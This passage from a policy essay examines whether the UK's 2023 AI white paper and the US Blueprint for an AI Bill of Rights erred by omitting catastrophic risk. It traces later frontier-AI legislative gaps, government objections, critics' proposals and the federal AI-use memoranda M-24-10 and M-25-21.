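Even on Smith's reading, the clause would keep the white paper's principle of regulating how AI is used. The law would cover a developer because an essential service depended on its model, regardless of what the model could do. It would presumably not cover a chatbot that could help someone start an epidemic if no power station or hospital relied on it. The clause is better suited to the dangers of 2026, when agents were breaking into computer systems, than to biological weapons.

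Smith objected that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and can't risk deterring their makers. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those figures are less worrying for lawmakers than she suggests. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, and the EU, which does regulate general-purpose models, had a rate only four percentage points higher.

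Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The bill was already in the House of Lords in mid-October. Peers were due to debate the new clause on 26 October, at the last stage where they could make substantial changes, and the Commons would have had little time for it afterwards. Parliament was being asked to approve a broad power at short notice and leave the important choices to regulations. Even if Parliament passes the clause, developers cannot know what it requires of them until ministers make those regulations.

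### Ten gaps

On 18 November a committee of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs published a list of what was missing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states plainly that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It identifies ten gaps, and nearly all of them were already there in the white paper:

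| Gap in 2026 | The white paper's position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Promised proposals on "thresholds or triggers" within a year |
| Statutory powers for access to models | None proposed |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Encouraged voluntary assurance |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | None; at most, developers might report large models |
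| Safety evidence before release | Suggested that regulators might require regular testing in their own fields |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | None proposed for developers |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Only what sector regulators already had |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Promised to pay attention to open-source models |
| Liability and redress | Left the law unchanged for the time being |
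| Protection for whistleblowers | None proposed |

Neither the white paper nor the Blueprint set a threshold for how much danger is too much. Without one, a government has no standard for stopping a release, and a company that has to submit safety evidence doesn't know what the evidence must show.

Because of the gaps on access and on halting deployment, much still depended on companies' goodwill. Suppose the Institute tested a chatbot in November 2026 and concluded that it gave a novice serious help with a pathogen, but the company's own staff disagreed. The company could release the chatbot anyway and refuse the next test. The committee wrote more generally that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

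Biden's order would have closed only some of these ten gaps. Its reporting duty relates to the fourth and fifth, but the order gave officials no right to examine a model themselves and no power to halt a release. A British law that closed all ten would go well beyond anything either national government has had.

The gap on irreversible release is probably the hardest for Britain to close alone. Chinese companies publish the weights of increasingly capable models, and anyone in Britain can download them. The committee acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. It therefore proposed combining several approaches, including targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention.

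The report has no legal force. By convention, the government replies to a Commons committee report within two months, so its reply would be due by mid-January 2027.

### The business secretary's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave an early indication of the reply when he told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it imposed a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also thought that compulsory independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and that no single country could pass such a law by itself.

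His timing was awkward because six days earlier Burnham had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had also just said that testing before release should become normal. Neither was necessarily asking for a British statute, so the government's position was consistent as long as it expected other countries to agree to common rules. Britain would chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham planned to use that position to seek a global code.

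If Reynolds meant any law on frontier AI, his claim that no single country could pass one is too strong. California, a single state, has one, although it has the advantage that many frontier developers have their headquarters there. But California's law does not require independent testing before release, so it is not a precedent for that duty. The concern about access is more serious. Constantin adds that officials feared the Institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. That access is valuable. The Institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. If a company kept its model out of Britain because of a compulsory test, the Institute might learn less than it does now.

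Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI that companies sell in Britain. Countries do this with foreign cars and medicines, and manufacturers usually comply because they want the customers. But a frontier AI developer that left the British market would be harder to replace than a carmaker, because only a handful of companies make frontier models and none of the leading ones is British.

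How the companies would respond is uncertain, and the evidence from the EU suggests delays more than withdrawal. Reynolds also assumes that Britain would keep its access without passing a law. Narayan's account of the autumn negotiations gives some reason to doubt that, because Britain had no frontier law then and still had to work to keep the Institute's access.

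## Was leaving catastrophic risk out a mistake?

Leaving catastrophic risk out was probably a mistake, though it did less damage than the strongest criticism implies, and the omission is harder to excuse in the white paper than in the Blueprint. By 2022 officials in both countries had good reason to know that very capable AI might cause a catastrophe. It is much less clear that the two papers held their governments back.

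The charge combines three claims:

1. Officials could have foreseen the risk when they wrote the papers.
2. A government's flagship paper on AI influences whom it hires and what it funds.
3. Because the Blueprint left the risk out and the white paper gave it one sentence, both governments lacked the means to assess frontier models when they needed them.

The best-known critics of 2023 did not go that far. Most wanted fairly modest additions, and some liked the white paper.

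### What the critics asked for

Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues made a similar complaint about an official review of Britain's computing needs early in 2023, probably a few weeks before the white paper came out. They worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenAI. Their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* called the review a "missed opportunity" because it had only one short paragraph acknowledging that compute-intensive AI posed new risks, and no recommendations about them. They wanted companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, and cloud providers to check who their largest customers were.

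Ministers floated the reporting idea in the white paper, so these critics had got a hearing, if not a policy.

In its response to the white paper, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) warned that parts of it were "at risk of quickly becoming outdated". CLTR wanted technical standards for all foundation model developers immediately, but only "groundwork" for special rules on frontier models. It also proposed a voluntary pilot in which leading companies would report their compute use and capability test results to the government. Carnegie UK's *Response to AI Strategy White Paper* was harsher. The charity thought events had already overtaken the white paper, and it urged ministers to adopt the precautionary principle, which roughly means acting against a serious risk before the evidence is complete.

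Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues gave similar advice that year to the US office that had written the Blueprint. They wrote in *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* that frontier models needed specific regulation and that regulators needed to see more of how companies develop them.

The most official criticism came from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (31 August 2023), said the white paper's approach was "already risking falling behind the pace of development of AI" and called for a "tightly-focussed" AI bill that autumn. The report listed existential risk last among twelve challenges and reported evidence that AI might help someone develop new biological or chemical weapons.

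However, the MPs also called the use of existing regulators "a sensible starting point", and the only content they specified for the bill was the duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. That duty would not have bound developers. Their main worry was delay. They calculated that new legislation was unlikely before late 2025 if the King's Speech in November contained no bill. The speech contained none, as WiredGov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) records, and the delay proved longer than the MPs had forecast.

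### Could officials have foreseen the risk?

Policymakers could have foreseen this kind of risk, but they could hardly have foreseen how quickly it would develop. Ritchie and colleagues note that the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, the same year. In its 2021 strategy, the British government had promised work on catastrophic risks.

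More practical advice was also available before ChatGPT's release. Heim and Anderljung (2022, *Future of Compute Review*) sent the British government a submission dated 5 August 2022, 18 days after the government's first paper on AI regulation and 60 days before the Blueprint. According to GovAI, the submission emphasised the risks from advanced systems that depend on large amounts of compute, and recommended ways to prevent misuse while giving researchers safe access.

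Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that one specialist, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy at the White House science office and the National Security Council. He later ran the think tank RAND and called for licences for advanced AI. Some people at the White House had very likely thought about AI and biological weapons, but they were probably not the ones writing the Blueprint.

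Another possible excuse is the speed of AI progress. Sir Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, told MPs in May 2023 that large generative models had surprised everyone, including people very close to the field. CLTR had warned the government that its framework might date quickly, and still found that things changed faster than it had expected. This is a fair excuse for the Blueprint, which was finished before ChatGPT was released, but a poor one for British ministers, who wrote in the white paper that language models were advancing rapidly and might create unforeseen risks.

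### Did the papers decide where staff and money went?

There is surprisingly little evidence that leaving catastrophic risk out was a mistake. The British government did not have to rewrite the white paper to fund the Foundation Model Taskforce or to turn it from an industrial project into a safety one. It gave the Taskforce £100 million just 26 days after publishing the white paper, and had made it a safety project within about two months.

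Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, complained at the time in *What's the rush* that most of the activity and investment was going to industrial policy and research projects, including the Taskforce, rather than to the overstretched regulators that were supposed to carry out the white paper. If he was right, the white paper could not secure funding even for its own framework.

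The 2021 strategy also complicates the critics' case, because flagship papers seem to have little effect unless someone with authority takes them up. The strategy included catastrophic risk and set deadlines, but there is little public sign that the promised work happened before the white paper. In the United States, only five of fifteen departments mentioned the Blueprint in its first year or so. It became influential later, when President Biden told his budget office to draw on it for rules that agencies had to follow.

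### Did the omissions leave governments without the means to test models?

Both governments lacked the means to assess catastrophic risk from AI. OpenAI had chosen GPT-4's testers itself, and in June 2023 the British department responsible for AI had only one researcher in the field.

The omissions probably didn't cause this, because the government that said more about the risk ended up with less power over developers. In the white paper, British ministers named existential risk, floated a reporting duty and promised that language models would be "a core focus" of their monitoring, but by December 2026 Britain had no such duty. The Blueprint contains none of this, yet the United States had a reporting duty 481 days after it was published.

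Two countries are too few to prove much, and the American duty lasted less than a year. But the comparison suggests that other things mattered more than the documents' content, particularly whether a leader was willing to act and already had a suitable law. Biden had the Defense Production Act. Rishi Sunak and his successors would have needed a new statute to impose a comparable duty, and they kept deciding to wait.

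A bolder paper might still have saved time. The real British testing team took about a year to go from one researcher to testing unreleased models. If the government had set up the team in July 2022, when it published its first paper on AI regulation, the same schedule would have had it testing models by the summer of 2023, too late for GPT-4 but roughly a year sooner than it actually did. No model released during that year is known to have caused a catastrophe, so Britain mainly lost experience, along with a chance to agree terms of access before the companies grew more powerful. That loss matters, but people who call the omission reckless usually have a different one in mind.

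### The drafters' defence

Alondra Nelson, who oversaw the Blueprint, explained its purpose in an interview seven months after its release. She said that "even with GPT-4" Americans keep the same fundamental rights and the same employment and civil rights laws (Stening, 2023, *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work*). The Blueprint was only one part of a wider programme that included competition policy and talks with the European Union.

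The Blueprint's technical companion could have included a paragraph on testing for dangerous abilities without changing the document's purpose, since safety is the first of its five principles. The argument that catastrophic risks such as pandemics were outside the Blueprint's scope is even weaker when applied to the white paper, which was meant to cover AI across the whole economy and explicitly assigned existential risk to one of its new functions.

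Nelson also thought that documented harms deserved more attention. In remarks that BigDATAwire published in 2025, she recalled flawed insurance algorithms, and discriminatory systems that caused people to lose homes and jobs. In the 2023 interview she spoke of a "spectrum of risks" and said "the jury is still out on superintelligence". She was "not terribly compelled" by arguments that nobody could understand or control AI.

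Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, was blunter. When it launched, Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022) quoted him on the need to use technology in ways that "reinforce our highest values". A year later he told Politico that the focus on cataclysmic risk was "speculative science fiction", and asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were. He also feared that Congress would give AI only "one shot" before losing interest, and would waste it on the wrong problem. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other risks.

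These are good questions about extinction, where the evidence was thin. They weaken the case for testing whether a chatbot helps with a biological weapon less, because that claim is narrower and can be checked. Nelson herself said that governments must always worry about "adversarial actors", and about people who are just messing around with a powerful tool. The "one shot" argument concerns legislation, and the Blueprint was not a bill, so adding another paragraph to it would not have made Congress less willing to legislate.

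Others argued that the Blueprint was already the right answer to the new fears. In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Center for American Progress (2023) noted that technologists were warning of catastrophe and calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It thought a pause was unlikely, given the competition between companies, and unhelpful without a plan, which it said the Blueprint provided. The Blueprint was a decent start as a plan for hiring and housing, but nobody could have used it to work out what to look for in GPT-5.

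### Would early rules have been wrong?

Some of them probably would have been. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Schuett and colleagues, who supported frontier regulation, acknowledged that defining its scope was challenging. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations later confirmed this to some extent, since it covered few, if any, finished models while it was in force.

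Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, raised another concern. She told Politico that licences would entrench existing monopolies because only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on catastrophic risk, answered that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones alone. Politico reported that the foundation had its own ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". Raji's objection is strong against licences, which can keep newcomers out, but much weaker against a duty to report, which costs little compared with training a frontier model.

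Uncertainty was also no reason to avoid finding out more, and Sunak seems to have recognised this. He told a committee of MPs in July 2023 that the first steps might not need legislation and that the government should "get in there and do safety evaluation on the models". That is a sensible reply to the critics, but it also supports creating a testing team, which the white paper had not proposed. Ritchie and colleagues recount that by February 2024 CLTR was warning that moving too slowly also did harm, including to businesses that did not know what rules to expect.

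### Did the tools carry over?

A softer defence is that the two papers supplied the tools for frontier policy, even if they did not aim them at catastrophes. Data & Society's *Alondra Nelson*, a profile of one of its own advisers, calls the Blueprint a "cornerstone" of Biden's 2023 order. That is fair for the order's civil rights provisions. For the frontier provisions, the record is patchy:

| Tool | In the earlier paper | In frontier policy in 2023 |
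|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Blueprint: test in realistic conditions and compare with human performance | Companies promised to test for help with weapons, hacking and self-copying |
| Independent evaluation | Blueprint: unfiltered access that a company cannot revoke without good reason | Outside testers and rewards for finding faults; in Britain, a state institute with access by agreement |
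| Option not to deploy | Blueprint: tests may lead to a decision not to release | Missing from the July commitments; neither government could block a release |
| Compute reporting | White paper: perhaps a legal duty for models "over a certain size" | A duty above 10²⁶ operations in the United States, none in Britain |

Testing remained part of AI policy after the turn to frontier risk, but it was used to answer new questions, and a test's usefulness depends mostly on the questions it is meant to answer. Independent evaluation became more expert, but it also became less independent because evaluators needed the company's consent.

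Compute reporting carried over most clearly into later policy, though in the United States rather than Britain. American officials need not have got the idea from the white paper, since the same small group of researchers was advising both governments, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also written that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. Biden's order included versions of two of the proposals that Whittlestone and colleagues had put to Britain, on reporting and on checking cloud customers, but Britain made neither of them law.

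The British idea of recording near misses took longer to return. In the white paper, the UK government said its central risk function would look at how other industries record failures and near misses. In October 2026, ministers were still considering how to get reports of AI near misses.

### Did frontier policy push present harms aside?

By mid-2023, some people thought the governments were paying too much attention to catastrophic risk. In its response to the white paper, Connected by Data, a British campaign group, warned that an "overfocus on remote and extreme risks" could lead to near-term harms being overlooked. In *What are the main shortcomings of the 'pro-innovation approach to AI regulation'*, Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues blamed "questionable claims about existential AI threats" for the sudden political interest in regulation. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really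 an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group published an open letter to Sunak with more than 100 signatories. They called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

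The British evidence gives this complaint some support. The Taskforce received £100 million in April 2023, while regulators got a £10 million fund to build up their AI skills only in February 2024. The Conservatives left office without introducing even the mild "due regard" duty. However, they did not legislate on frontier models either, and they had decided against early legislation in 2022, before frontier AI was on the agenda. The summit is therefore unlikely to have displaced a law on everyday harms.

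Some groups concerned with everyday harms also wanted obligations on developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, told the Commons science committee that obligations should fall on developers as well as on providers and users. In February 2024 it credited the government with strengthening its "initially light-touch approach" in response to general-purpose AI, but stressed that AI was already causing harm in many everyday contexts (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024).

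The complaint is weaker in the United States, because the most detailed rules on everyday harms came after the turn to frontier risk. On 28 March 2024, 150 days after Biden's order, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 on federal agencies' own use of AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

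Under the memorandum, a federal hospital that used the sepsis software from the Blueprint would have had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, have someone independent of its developers evaluate it, and keep monitoring it. The Blueprint could only recommend these steps. The memorandum exempted national security systems and did not cover private hospitals, but where it applied, it turned the option not to deploy a system into an obligation, which nobody had done for frontier models.

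Trump ordered a revision of the memorandum in January 2025, and the budget office replaced it on 3 April with M-25-21. The new version has a single category, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to comply. It kept more of the Blueprint than one might expect:

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Monitoring during use | Required | Required |
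| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required where appropriate |
| Specific steps against algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required | Dropped |
| Choice to opt out in favour of a person | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Stopping use of systems that do not comply | Required, with waivers | Required, with waivers |

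The losses matter, especially to someone who never learns that software helped to turn down their claim. But concern about catastrophe did not cause them. The same administration had ended the reporting duty on frontier developers ten weeks earlier, so both agendas advanced under Biden and were set back under Trump. Nor did catastrophic risk crowd out other harms in Congress. When Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, it had placed no duties on frontier developers.

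Attention is still limited, so people who worry about everyday harms have reason to guard their share of it. In December 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* was still urging the administration to adopt the AI Bill of Rights. But the two camps have moved closer together. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus of debate, but it takes long-term risks seriously and says that highly capable models "already demand urgent governance".
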